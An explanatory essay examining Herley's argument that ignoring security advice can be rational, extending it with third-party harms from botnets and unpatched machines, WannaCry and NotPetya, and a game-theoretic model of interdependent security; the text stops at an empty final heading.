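# When individually rational neglect of security produces collective insecurity

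## Why might ignoring security advice be rational, and whose losses does the argument count?

Banks, employers, software makers and government agencies tell computer users to choose long passwords, use a different one for every account, check a web address before typing anything into the page, install updates promptly and take browser warnings seriously. People ignore much of this advice. Security specialists used to blame laziness or clumsy security tools, and called for more education or better design. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research proposed another explanation, the rational-rejection thesis. He argued that people reject the advice because following it burdens them more than the attacks do, and that they are right to do so on a cost-benefit basis.

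Much of the trouble with the thesis is that a neglected computer can harm strangers, so a choice that makes sense for each person can leave everybody worse protected. The same problem now arises in AI, where a company that trains a model, or a person who runs one, can save money by skipping a safeguard while somebody else bears the harm. How far the thesis applies depends on whose losses Herley counted.

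### What a piece of advice has to be worth

Herley's starting point is expected loss, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If a fraction p of users fall victim to some attack each year, and each victim loses H, the average user's expected loss is p × H. A precaution lowers the probability by some amount, Δp, so it is worth Δp × H to the average user. On the other side stands the effort cost, the time and attention that following the advice takes. Advice pays only if

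effort cost < Δp × H

In his account, specialists commonly applied a much weaker standard, counting any advice that lowered the risk at all as good. The two standards give different answers when attacks are rare, because everyone has to follow the advice, often daily, but only the people who would otherwise have become victims benefit.

His simplest example is an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim 10 hours to clean up. The average user's expected loss is six minutes a year, or 0.98 seconds a day, so advice that takes longer than that to follow each day wastes more of people's time than the attack does. This limit assumes the advice stops the attack completely. Advice that halved the risk would justify about half a second a day.

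Herley made the same calculation for phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank or shop to collect people's passwords. He assumed that 0.37% of users fall victim each year and again that each spends 10 hours cleaning up, which averages 2.22 minutes a year per user. Spending one minute a day reading web addresses carefully takes 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long. For advice that halves the phishing risk, he put the most time it could justify at 0.36 seconds a day, but by his own rule the limit is half that, so his error favours the advice. He valued time at twice the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour and counted 180 million American adults online. The daily minute costs them $15.9 billion a year, against $96 million for the victims' clean-up time.

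A second calculation divides the $60 million a year stolen through phishing in the US by 180 million users, which gives 33 cents per user per year. That is less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage.

The $60 million estimate comes from an earlier paper, *A Profitless Endeavor*, in which Herley and Florêncio (2008) multiplied four numbers: 165 million users, the 0.37% who type a password into a phishing site, a guess that half of those lose control of the account, and a loss of $200 per victim. They warned that the answer "might easily be off by a factor of two or more", and it was about fifty times lower than an estimate by the research firm Gartner. If Gartner was right, the loss per user rises to about $17 a year, but spending a minute a day reading web addresses still costs each user about $88 a year, so it still isn't worthwhile. Quicker habits might be, since a check that took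 ten seconds a day would cost about $15 a year and would roughly break even if it stopped all phishing.

The $200 is more doubtful than the other figures. It is the median loss in Gartner's survey, and the mean was $886. An expected loss should use the mean, because the median hides the few people who lose a great deal. Herley and Florêncio chose the median because a handful of unverified claims can dominate the results of a loss survey. In one US survey of identity theft, the surveyors threw out a single claimed loss of $485,000 that would have raised the national total from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion. Using Gartner's mean instead of the median raises the 33 cents to about $1.50. That is still small, but if some of the very large claims are true, the median leaves out the kind of loss that a cautious person worries about most.

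Current figures don't settle the matter. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), a count of complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, records losses of $215.8 million from 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints, out of $20.877 billion for all reported internet crime. Divided among Herley's 180 million users, that is $1.20 each for phishing and spoofing and $116 each for all reported internet crime. These figures cover only victims who complained, so they are not comparable with an estimate for the whole population. The phishing total also depends on how the FBI classifies crimes. It lists business email compromise, in which criminals use a hijacked or imitated business mailbox to divert payments, as a separate crime with losses of $3.05 billion, and some of those cases presumably begin with a phished password.

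### The private test and the population test

Herley switches between two comparisons without much warning. The first is between the effort of following the advice and the losses that the user personally avoids by following it. For online banking in the United States, those losses are close to zero. Wells Fargo and Fidelity both promised to refund unauthorised withdrawals in full. A federal rule, Regulation E, limits the customer's share to $50 for anyone who reports the loss within two days, and a bank may not raise the limit because the customer was careless, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. The 33 cents is therefore what users would lose if banks refunded nobody, whereas with refunds a phishing victim loses mostly time.

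The second comparison, for the population as a whole, is between the value of all users' effort and the total direct losses, including those that banks absorb. An hour a year from every American adult online is worth $2.6 billion at Herley's rate, so advice that takes an hour a year has to prevent at least that much in annual losses to be worthwhile. If the effort is worth more than the total losses from an attack, advice against that attack would leave the population worse off even if it worked perfectly.

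These tests can give different results. A precaution that takes ten cents' worth of a customer's time and saves the bank a dollar fails the private test, because the customer gets nothing back, but passes the population test. The private test alone would therefore show only that customers may sensibly leave their banks to pay. Herley goes further, arguing that the advice he examined fails both tests, or at least that nobody has shown it passes, so it is wrong to accuse him of considering only the selfish user.

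But he counts the costs of online financial fraud for only four parties: the attacker, the bank, the customer who becomes a victim and the customer who doesn't. In direct costs, the attacker gains what the bank and the victim lose. The indirect costs include damage to the bank's reputation, the victim's hours on the phone and everybody else's effort in following advice. Some of these are large. If a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed a password reset at $10 each, the resets would cost the bank $48 million, not far below his figure for all American phishing losses. He leaves out third parties, the people and organisations harmed by a system they neither run nor supply. If an attacker takes over a customer's computer and uses it to knock a stranger's website offline, the stranger's loss is not counted.

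Leaving out losses to outsiders probably doesn't change the result for phishing. The stolen money and the victims' clean-up time total about $156 million, roughly a hundredth of the cost of users spending a minute a day on precautions. Losses to outsiders would have to exceed $15 billion a year to reverse the result. The omission matters for precautions that take little effort and protect many strangers, because the losses they prevent for others could outweigh the effort.

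### Passwords, web addresses and certificates

Herley examined three kinds of advice: password rules, reading web addresses to spot phishing sites, and browser warnings about certificates, the electronic documents that a website uses to prove its identity.

On passwords, he cited an estimate that a typical user has 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, each used at about 3.9 sites. Following the rule against re-use would therefore multiply the number of passwords to remember by 3.9. This would protect the user if a criminal stole a password from one site and tried it on another, but not against a program that records keystrokes. A very strong password also helps little at a site that locks an account after a few wrong guesses, where a six-digit PIN would be enough, although strength does matter if a thief can attack the password offline. He admitted that nobody knew how often each kind of theft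 happens.

Advice on web addresses has to keep changing because phishers adapt to it. People learned to distrust misspelled names, so phishers began putting the correct name in the wrong part of the address, and the instructions grew until users were in effect learning how web addresses are structured.

Herley's argument about certificates is his most striking and, I think, his weakest. He found "no evidence of a single user being saved from harm" by a certificate warning, and concluded that practically all these warnings are false alarms, set off by legitimate sites with expired or mismatched certificates. But he also noticed that phishing sites in 2009 almost never triggered a warning because attackers preferred to go without a certificate rather than risk one. If so, the warnings were deterring one kind of attack, a benefit that would not appear in a count of users saved by a warning.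 Herley did accept that certificates should be kept.

A commenter signing as RH made the general version of this point on Bruce Schneier's blog, below a post of the paper's abstract (Schneier 2009, *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice*). RH argued that phishing would become more lucrative and more common without anti-phishing education. One bank could save money by skipping it, but "all of them skipping it hurts everyone". In Herley's terms, p was measured while some people were taking precautions, and it may not stay the same if they stop.

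Herley has part of an answer in his 2008 paper with Florêncio, which models phishers as fishermen on an open sea. When phishing gets easier, more phishers arrive, they overfish, and the total catch falls, so more phishing need not mean more stolen money. But the model starts from a pool of money that phishers could steal, and that pool excludes the money of some users who are "too savvy to fall for phishing". If education makes some people savvy, ending it would enlarge the pool, and the model does not show that losses would then stay low.

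Herley's three cases do not include patching, the installation of software updates that close known security flaws. He mentions unpatched computers only in his paper's introduction, where he cites a study's figure of 12 minutes for how long an unpatched Windows PC lasts online before an attacker compromises it, and remarks that a user might then wonder what the point of basic precautions is. He estimated neither the effort of patching nor the harm that a hijacked machine does. All three of his cases concern precautions that mainly protect the user's own accounts, where leaving out harm to strangers weakens the argument least.

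### Two meanings of "externality"

The paper's title uses the word "externalities" in a confusing way. In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision, such as factory smoke. Herley uses the word for the effort users spend following advice.

Herley's treatment of users' effort as an externality is odd but not baseless, because he starts from the criminal's decision. He cites a spam campaign that sent 350 million messages and made $2,731 in sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds of somebody's attention, recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000. The spammer didn't bear that loss, so it was external to the spammer's decision. The time people spend guarding against crime is external to the criminal in the same way. It is also external to the people who write security advice, whom Herley compares to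 villagers overgrazing a common pasture, because each uses up a little more of users' attention.

Users, however, bear the effort of following security advice themselves and weigh it when deciding whether to comply. The externality of a user's neglect is the harm it does to others. The word "externalities" in Herley's title could easily lead readers to think he addresses that harm, but he addresses something close to the opposite, the effort that advice demands of users.

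### Do the people who ignore advice really weigh it up?

The arithmetic shows that ignoring advice can be the better choice, but not that people ignore it for that reason. Herley mostly infers this from the fact that users have rejected the advice, and he believes they have a better sense of the real risks than the experts do. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested the question experimentally in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities*. They gave 150 online workers simulated bank accounts holding up to $5 of real money and told each worker that there was a 1%, 20% or 50% chance of losing it to a simulated hacker. They then offered two-factor authentication, a code sent by text message at each login, and told participants how much of the risk it would remove.

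In the experiment by Redmiles and colleagues, more than half of the decisions were the best ones available, given what each participant's time was worth. In the middle range of risk, the share was 58% in the first round and 69% in the second. People chose far worse at the lowest risk, which is a problem for Herley's argument because it concerns rare attacks. Participants also knew the true odds, which nobody does when a browser warning appears. The experiment tested only private losses, since no bank refunded the player and nobody else was harmed. However, when Redmiles and colleagues used their data to model a whole market, they found that pressing everyone to adopt the precaution could cost more than it saved, while adoption by people at higher risk or with lower costs produced a gain. Herley had recommended something similar.

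His conclusions are milder than the title suggests. He wrote that "much, or even most" security advice is beneficial, and ended by saying that the paper is not "an encouragement to end-users to ignore security policies or advice". In *A fresh perspective on internet security* (2011) he called it "unarguably true" that a strong password is harder to guess, but said it was unclear whether the benefit exceeded the cost. He wanted advisers to find out how often each attack succeeds, aim advice at the people most at risk, withdraw outdated advice and rank the rest by importance. In 2009 the US government's list for home users had 51 tips, each with at least a page of text. Redmiles's *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education* (2019) still found experts "unable or unwilling" to say which of several hundred recommended behaviours mattered most.

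Someone could accept every figure in Herley's paper and still object to its thesis. A neglected machine can harm third parties, whose losses he left out. People may neglect security because they misjudge rare, very large losses. And individually sensible choices can add up to a level of insecurity that nobody would have chosen.

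## Who is harmed when a machine is left unpatched?

Herley's calculation leaves out the strangers an attacker can reach through someone else's computer. How much this omission matters depends on what happens to a device after its owner neglects it, most of which the owner doesn't see.

### How an attacker uses a neglected device

The attacker starts by scanning, using a program that contacts huge numbers of internet addresses and records which ones respond like a device with a known weakness. *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers* (Constantin, 2026) describes a botnet, a set of hijacked devices under an attacker's remote control, that looks for newly disclosed flaws within hours of their publication.

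An attacker usually needs either a factory-set password that the owner never changed or a flaw that the owner never patched to get in. The security company Fortinet (2026) found that a botnet called Evooo1Bot, active since July 2026, was trying ten known flaws in routers, office telephone systems and industrial equipment, the oldest from 2007 and the newest from 2025. When an attempt succeeds, a short script downloads the version of the malicious program that fits the device's processor. The device then contacts the attacker's server and carries out the orders it receives.

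Some orders are for denial-of-service attacks, in which many devices send traffic to one target at once until it can no longer answer its real visitors. Others are for sending spam or phishing messages. Today the most common order may be to act as a proxy, relaying a stranger's traffic through the owner's home connection so that it seems to come from an ordinary household. According to ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025), more than 96% of the commands sent to the Kimwolf botnet's devices turned them into proxies for resale. Criminals value the disguise, and SecurityBrief Asia's *Google disrupts IPIDEA's global hijacked device network* (2026) reports Google's finding that one such proxy network hid the activity of "hundreds of attacker groups".

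A proxy running on one device can also expose other devices on the home network. Home routers normally protect these devices by blocking connections that start from outside. Kimwolf's operators got around this by entering through proxy software already running on TV boxes and infecting other Android devices on the same network, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

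The owner rarely notices any of this. *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a related fraud in which infected boxes played video advertisements in a hidden window, and the owner paid for the bandwidth while somebody else sold access to the connection. Criminals have a good reason to be discreet, since an owner who notices a problem may fix it. *Economics of Malware* (van Eeten and Bauer, 2008), a study for the OECD, observed that malware writers deliberately keep the effect on the infected machine small and often aim their attacks elsewhere. In Herley's terms, the attacker has some control over H, the loss to the owner, and keeps it low.

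### The objection before Herley

Economists had identified the problem nine years before Herley's paper. In February 2000 attackers took over poorly protected computers on university networks and used them to shut down Yahoo and other large websites. The economist Hal Varian (2000) pointed out in a newspaper column that June, *Managing Online Security Risks*, that the takeover was a nuisance to the universities but that they did not bear most of the cost. He thought that making them liable for some of the damage would give them a stronger reason to secure their networks.

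He applied the same reasoning to antivirus software, in an example that Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* later repeated. A consumer might well spend $20 to stop a virus from destroying his hard disk, but he might not if the virus would only use his computer to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft.

Jean Camp and Catherine Wolfram made the point more formally in *Pricing Security*, also in 2000. They argued that computer security on a network is an externality and that markets will therefore supply too little of it. They compared an insecure computer to a source of air pollution and proposed a market in vulnerability credits modeled on carbon credits.

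### Adding strangers to the calculation

Herley's condition for worthwhile advice was that the effort cost be less than Δp × H, the fall in the probability of an attack multiplied by the victim's loss. Let E be what third parties lose when the machine is compromised. For society as a whole, the condition becomes

effort cost < Δp × (H + E)

The owner still has reason to compare the effort of patching only with Δp × H, the reduction in risk times the owner's own loss. Suppose a patch costs $5 in effort and lowers the yearly risk of compromise by 2 percentage points, and a compromise would cost the owner $100 and strangers $900. The private benefit, or the patch's value to the owner, is 2% of $100, which is $2. The social benefit, or its value to everyone including the owner, is 2% of $1,000, which is $20. An owner who refuses the patch saves $3 but leaves everyone together $15 worse off.

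Patching would benefit society even if strangers lost much less than $900. The patch costs $5 and cuts the risk of compromise by 2 percentage points, so it is worthwhile once the total loss from a compromise exceeds $250. Since the owner loses $100, that happens when strangers lose more than $150.

Losses to strangers do not settle the matter by themselves. In *Is there a cybersecurity market failure?*, Dourado objects that policy analysts are too quick to infer a market failure from an externality, which he calls "a colossal error". One of his reasons is that some externalities do not change what anybody ought to do. If the owner in the example stood to lose $300 instead of $100, the private benefit would be $6, and the owner would install the patch out of self-interest. If the patch cost $25, skipping it would be right even with the strangers' losses included. The objection to Herley therefore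 applies only where the effort cost lies between the private and the social benefit, here between $2 and $20. Whether much real security advice falls in that range depends on the size of E.

### Who pays for an infected computer

In 2007, Van Eeten and Bauer carried out 41 interviews with 57 professionals who were dealing with the damage from infected machines at internet providers, banks, software companies, domain registrars and other organisations. They wanted to know who bore the cost and whether those who paid could do anything about it.

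Many banks reimbursed customers for online fraud and also designed the online banking service, so they could weigh the losses against the cost of tighter controls. Internet providers had less control. Some cut off infected customers until their machines were clean, partly because other networks might otherwise block the provider's traffic. But the complaints providers received covered only a fraction of the infected machines on their networks.

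Online shops were worse placed because they had no influence over the home computers used in denial-of-service attacks, so they bought protection and treated it as a cost of doing business. Society bore the remaining costs of policing, compensating victims, and slower growth in online trade when people stay away.

Herley's omission barely weakens his case on phishing because banks both pay for the fraud and can reduce it. Under those conditions, van Eeten and Bauer argue, a customer's carelessness mostly moves a cost from one party to another, and overall security may not be far from the best level. Botnets are different because their victims usually have no dealings with the owners of the machines that attack them.

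The interviews also suggest that many owners do not knowingly leave others exposed to harm. When providers contacted customers with infected machines, the customers generally didn't know about the infection and often cooperated once they did. An infected machine also endangers its owner, since whoever controls it can record bank passwords. Van Eeten and Bauer concluded that home users have a strong reason to secure their computers but fail to perceive it. A security officer at a smaller provider suggested that this is because the risk is too small to get into the newspapers. At any time, 600 to 800 of his 400,000 customers, or at most 0.2%, had a security problem.

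They also doubted the comparison with pollution. A factory profits from the process that pollutes, whereas the owner of a hijacked computer gains nothing from the attack, and the criminal who does gain is outside the market. This is a fair point about blame and might make a reader reluctant to penalise the owner. But it doesn't change the inequality, because a $5 patch that prevents $20 of expected harm is worth installing whoever is at fault.

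### Botnets since 2016

The Mirai botnet, which made the problem famous, infected cameras, video recorders and home routers in 2016 by trying about sixty factory-set usernames and passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) puts its peak at about 600,000 devices. In September 2016 Mirai hit the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who writes about computer crime, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. A month later it attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the right server for a web address. For several hours many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites, while the owners of the infected devices lost some bandwidth.

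Attacks have since become about fifty times larger. In November 2025 the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets launched a 35-second attack that peaked at 31.4 terabits (31,400 gigabits) per second, according to The Hacker News (2026). Aisuru had emerged in late 2024, and Krebs on Security (2026) reports that its operators used it to seed Kimwolf in October 2025. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* lists routers, cameras, video recorders and some firewalls among the infected devices.

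In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The operators sold access to other criminals and in some cases demanded payment from victims. Some victims reported tens of thousands of dollars in losses and repair costs.

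Some of the people harmed were never the intended targets. Security Affairs' *Global law enforcement operation targets AISURU, Kimwolf, JackSkid botnet operators* describes how floods of traffic leaving infected homes, at more than 1.5 terabits per second, seriously disrupted the owners' broadband companies. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026), drawing on the network company Netscout's figures for the first half of the year, reports that very large attacks can also knock out a component of a network router and disconnect customers who were not being attacked.

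It is hard to say whether the total number of attacks is rising, because each company counts only attacks on its own customers. Netscout recorded 9.1 million attacks worldwide between January and June 2026, nearly a quarter more than a year earlier. The German firm Link11 recorded 42% fewer attacks in Europe over the same period, though the largest one it recorded was 85% bigger, according to ITPro's *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (2026).

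The effect of the police action is just as unclear. Cloudflare (2026), a company that shields websites from such attacks, blocked 130 attacks above one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. Cloudflare suggests that the takedown of the four botnets may explain the third-quarter drop. But the takedown came in March, immediately before the sixfold rise, so the timing fits this explanation poorly.

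### Is the harm large enough to change the answer?

The Justice Department's figures allow a rough estimate of E. According to court documents, the four botnets together issued more than 316,000 attack commands. If every command led to an attack that cost its victim $10,000, the total harm would be about $3.2 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of the three million devices, close to the $900 in the invented example. That average is surely too high, since many attacks hit well-protected targets and some commands achieve nothing. If one attack in a hundred cost $10,000, the harm would be about $10 per device. For the $5 patch to be worthwhile, about one in seven would have to cost that much.

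The risk of 2 percentage points also looks too high for an average person. The Justice Department says that hundreds of thousands of the infected devices were in the United States. Even if the number were 900,000, that would be one for every 200 of the 180 million adult internet users in Herley's calculation, or 0.5%. If each of those adults spent $5 on patching and this prevented all of these infections, each infection would have to cause $1,000 of harm for the patching to be worth its cost. Telling everybody to patch by hand could therefore fail Herley's population test even when harm to strangers is counted.

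That is a better defence of the rational-rejection thesis than one that ignores third parties, but it depends on averages. Botnets take over particular models of router, camera and TV box, whose owners face a far higher risk than 0.5%. Advice aimed at them could easily pass the test, and Herley himself wanted advisers to concentrate on the people most at risk. The estimate of E also leaves out what criminals do when they use hijacked home connections as proxies, which was nearly all of Kimwolf's activity. Nobody seems to have reliably estimated the cost of this proxy use.

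Krebs on Security describes several botnets competing for the same pool of vulnerable devices, which suggests that such devices are in short supply. This weakens another reply Herley could make, that one owner's patch spares strangers almost no harm because an attacker who loses one device simply hijacks another. Some attacks also need few devices. Cloudflare says that 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a server or website, and a home camera can send a few megabits per second, so a few dozen cameras may be enough. Removing one device from a botnet of that size makes a noticeable difference, whereas removing one from three million makes hardly any. The game theory of security deals with how such tiny contributions add up.

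### When governments use home routers

In a campaign that became public in April 2026, hackers from Russian military intelligence broke into home and office routers and changed the settings that computers use to find websites. Traffic then passed through the hackers' servers, where they could collect passwords and other login data. At its peak in December 2025, the operation had connections from more than 18,000 devices in at least 120 countries, according to RFE/RL's *An Audacious Cyber Hack By Russian Military Intelligence Sets Off Global Alarms*. The main targets were email providers and government agencies, including foreign ministries and police forces.

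Computer Weekly's *Russian cyber spies targeting consumer, Soho routers* reports the British authorities' view that the hackers targeted widely and used poorly monitored equipment to reach larger organisations. The routers' owners were also exposed, since their traffic went through the hackers' servers, but most were presumably of no interest to a foreign intelligence service and lost little that they would notice. The botnet that Constantin describes is similar, with 1,500 routers, most of them in the United States, linked to the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon. Such harm is hard to put in dollars, so an estimate built from the bills of denial-of-service victims leaves it out.

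### WannaCry and NotPetya

The two best-known disasters of neglected patching took place in 2017, after a patch was available. Microsoft had released it on 14 March to fix a flaw in how Windows computers share files. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency had developed to exploit that flaw.

WannaCry struck on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment to unlock them. It also scanned the local network and random internet addresses for other machines with the same flaw, and spread to them without anyone clicking on anything. The program reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries before a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found and registered a web address whose existence switched it off. Estimates of the worldwide loss range from hundreds of millions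 of dollars to $4 billion.

The National Audit Office (2017) found in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. Only 34 of the 80 had infected machines; others had shut down systems or lost contact with the rest of the health service. The office also reported an estimate by NHS England, which leads the health service, that hospitals had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Neither the patients nor the uninfected trusts had a say in when the infected hospitals updated their computers.

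NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. The attackers, whom the American and British governments later identified as Russian military hackers, hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that many firms used to file taxes. Once inside a company, it used EternalBlue to infect unpatched machines and stole passwords from memory to log in to patched ones. A single unpatched computer could expose the computers of colleagues who had installed every update. NotPetya made files unrecoverable, even for victims who paid the ransom. Andy Greenberg (2018), in *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, reported a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage, including about $870 million at the drug company Merck and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk.

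Much of this damage fell on the organisations with the unpatched machines, so neither case is a pure example of harm to strangers. But each infected computer also went on to attack others, which harms strangers even when every victim bears only its own damage. Suppose each infection leads on average to half an infection elsewhere, each of those to half of another, and so on. Each original infection then leads to one further infection in total (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …), so if every infection costs its victim $100, strangers lose $100 on top of the first owner's $100. During the first hours of WannaCry, each infection must have caused more than one other on average, or the outbreak would not have grown.

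NotPetya also counts against security specialists' simple advice to install software updates promptly, because its first victims caught it by installing one.

### When the owner is not at fault

Some owners could not have prevented infection because their devices came with malware already installed. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes more than 10 million Android devices that criminals had infected this way. In November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. According to Krebs on Security, Google concluded that the manufacturer, Videostrong, had installed the malware itself and sold access to criminals. IT-Online's *Set-top box botnet hit more than 41 000 SA homes* (2026) reports that security researchers counted 41,651 affected devices in South African homes alone, and that such a device can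 look and perform normally.

Researchers who study these infections advise buyers to choose familiar brands and check for Google's certification, but Videostrong's boxes were certified. Removing the malware would not have helped either, because it reinstalls itself, according to Cybernews' *Certified Android TV maker Videostrong backdoored its own devices*. The security firm Synthient told owners to throw the boxes away.

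In the inequality, Δp is zero for any amount of patching on such a box. Replacing the box does reduce the probability of compromise, which is 100% because the compromise has already happened. On the invented figures, a new box would prevent $1,000 of harm, $100 of it to the owner. Many owners would probably replace the box if they knew it was compromised, so these botnets persist more because of ignorance than because owners decide that strangers' losses don't count.

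Some owners cannot secure the devices they have. A security specialist told Computer Weekly that routers often stay in use long after the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, and that he regularly finds components in them that are years out of date. Some of the cameras that Mirai hijacked had built-in passwords that the owner could not change. The owner's only remedy is to buy another device, which costs much more than $5. Manufacturers or internet providers may be able to deal with the problem more cheaply.

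Attackers hijack servers in data centres as well as devices in homes. Such a server has a connection hundreds of times faster than a home camera's, and Link11's researchers told ITPro that a few thousand of them can easily outweigh millions of household devices.

### Why some delay makes sense

Organisations often have better reasons than households for leaving machines unpatched. Interviewees told van Eeten and Bauer that patching critical systems could cost millions, so some companies waited for months and installed several patches together. A few never patched, because they judged the disruption riskier than a break-in.

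In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002), Steve Beattie and colleagues tried to find the best time to install a patch. A new patch may itself be faulty, but that risk falls as other users discover the faults and the supplier corrects them. Meanwhile, the risk of attack through the unpatched flaw rises. The best time to patch is when the two expected losses balance. From data on past patches, Beattie and colleagues identified two good times, 10 and 30 days after release.

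Their result supports a delay of weeks at most. WannaCry arrived 59 days after the patch was released and NotPetya 105 days after, so organisations that still had the flaw by then had waited far longer than that. The model also counts only the losses of the organisation that runs the machine. That organisation bears all the losses from a faulty patch but only some of those from a compromise, so including third parties' losses would make the best delay shorter. Faster attackers would also shorten it, and some now scan for a new flaw within hours.

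Researchers have also disagreed about whether frequent patching helps at all. Anderson and Moore recount Eric Rescorla's argument that when software has many undiscovered flaws, removing one barely reduces an attacker's chance of finding another, while the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. He therefore opposed frequent patching unless others were likely to rediscover the same flaws. Andy Ozment then studied the FreeBSD operating system and found that such rediscovery was likely. Even if Rescorla was right, an owner gains nothing by ignoring a public patch, because attackers can read it too.

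### Which advice protects other people

Advice about devices protects strangers much more than advice about accounts, which mainly protects the user and the company that refunds the user. Most of the router advice in the table comes from an American and allied warning about the Russian campaign, summarised in *NSA, FBI Warn of Russian GRU Router Exploits Targeting Sensitive Data* (Smith, 2026).

| Advice | Who gains most |
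|---|---|
| Use a different strong password for every account | The user, and a bank that refunds losses |
| Read web addresses to spot phishing | The user, and a bank that refunds losses |
| Heed certificate warnings | The user, and the user's employer if the account is a work one |
| Install updates on computers | The user and strangers |
| Change the factory password on routers and cameras | Mostly strangers |
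| Switch off remote management of the router | Strangers, and the household |
| Replace devices that no longer receive updates | Strangers, and the household |

The division is not perfectly clean, because a criminal who takes over somebody's email can use it to deceive the owner's friends, so even a password has some value to others. The Russian campaign is also a partial answer to Herley's claim that practically all certificate warnings are false alarms. The official advice is to take these warnings seriously because they may mean somebody is intercepting the connection, and for a person with a hijacked router, the warning could be the only visible clue.

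The first three cases in the table are Herley's: passwords, web addresses and certificates. The others also differ in the effort they require. Reading web addresses takes time every day, whereas an owner changes a router's password once, and a computer that updates itself needs almost no attention. At Herley's rate of $14.50 an hour, ten minutes spent changing a password costs $2.42, or about 48 cents a year over five years of use. If the change lowers the yearly risk of compromise by 2 percentage points, it is worthwhile when a compromise would cost everyone combined more than about $24. If it lowers the risk by only half a point, the threshold is about $97.

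## How can sensible individual choices add up to collective insecurity?

In the example of the $5 patch, harm ran one way, from a careless owner to strangers. But most people's neglect endangers others, and they are in turn at risk from other people's neglect. The value of a precaution to one person then depends on what everybody else does, so Δp, the fall in risk used in Herley's calculation, is no longer fixed. Economists call this interdependent security and analyse it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

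### Two neighbours

Kunreuther and Heal (2003) developed the standard model in *Interdependent Security* by asking whether airlines have enough reason to search baggage. An airline can search every bag its own passengers check in and still lose an aircraft to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that searches none.

In the version with two parties, each can pay c for protection. A party that doesn't pay has a probability p of suffering a direct attack, in which it loses L. Protection removes this risk, but an unprotected neighbour can still pass on harm with probability q. A party can lose L only once, since the same aircraft, for example, can't be destroyed twice.

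If the neighbour protects, a direct attack is the only danger. Protection costs c and prevents an expected loss of pL, so it is worth buying when c < pL.

If the neighbour doesn't protect, a party that buys protection expects to lose c + qL altogether. A party that doesn't buy it expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL. The factor 1 − p is there because harm through the neighbour makes a difference only if a direct attack hasn't already done the damage. Protection is worth buying when

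c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL

which simplifies to

c < pL(1 − q)

This limit is lower than pL because a party that protects itself may still suffer the loss through its neighbour. Protection therefore always pays if it costs less than pL(1 − q) and never pays if it costs more than pL. In between, it pays only if the neighbour protects itself too.

If p is 20%, q is 50% and L is $1,000, the two limits are $100 and $200. The table shows one party's expected loss, including the price of protection.

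| One party's choice | Neighbour protects | Neighbour doesn't protect |
|---|---|---|
| Protect, at a price of $150 | $150 | $650 |
| Protect, at a price of $250 | $250 | $750 |
| Don't protect | $200 | $600 |

When protection costs $150, there are two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither party gains by changing only its own choice. If both protect, each pays $150, and a party that stopped would expect to lose $200. If neither protects, each expects to lose $600, and a party that started protecting alone would expect to lose $650. Kunreuther and Heal found that identical parties face the same two equilibria, in which either everyone invests in protection or no one does, over a wide range of costs and risks.

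When protection costs $250, the only remaining equilibrium is for neither party to protect. A party whose neighbour protects would rather risk $200 than pay $250, and a party whose neighbour doesn't protect would rather lose $600 than $750. Each therefore loses $600, though they could have prevented this by paying $250 each. The same happens at any price between $200 and $600.

If nobody protects, an adviser applying Herley's private test to protection priced at $150 would find it worth $100 to its buyer and agree that people are right to refuse it. If everyone protects, the same adviser would find it worth $200 and recommend it. Both answers are correct, but the test takes other people's behaviour as given, so it can justify whichever habit people already have. RH's comment on Schneier's blog made a similar objection.

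Herley's population test does better here. Two people who both take the precaution prevent $1,200 of expected losses between them, so it passes whether it costs them $150 or $250 each. Herley could reasonably say that he never defended neglecting a precaution like this one. But then users' rejection of a piece of advice is weak evidence about whether the advice is good, and he relied on that evidence when he inferred that users were right.

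The problem at $150 depends on the assumption that a party can lose only once. If direct and indirect losses added up, an unprotected party with an unprotected neighbour would expect to lose $700. Protection would save $200 whatever the neighbour did, so both parties would buy it at $150, and only the problem at $250 would remain. The assumption fits ransomware that has already encrypted a disk fairly well, but it fits a hijacked internet connection less well, because a second intruder can slow the connection further.

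### Coordination and tipping

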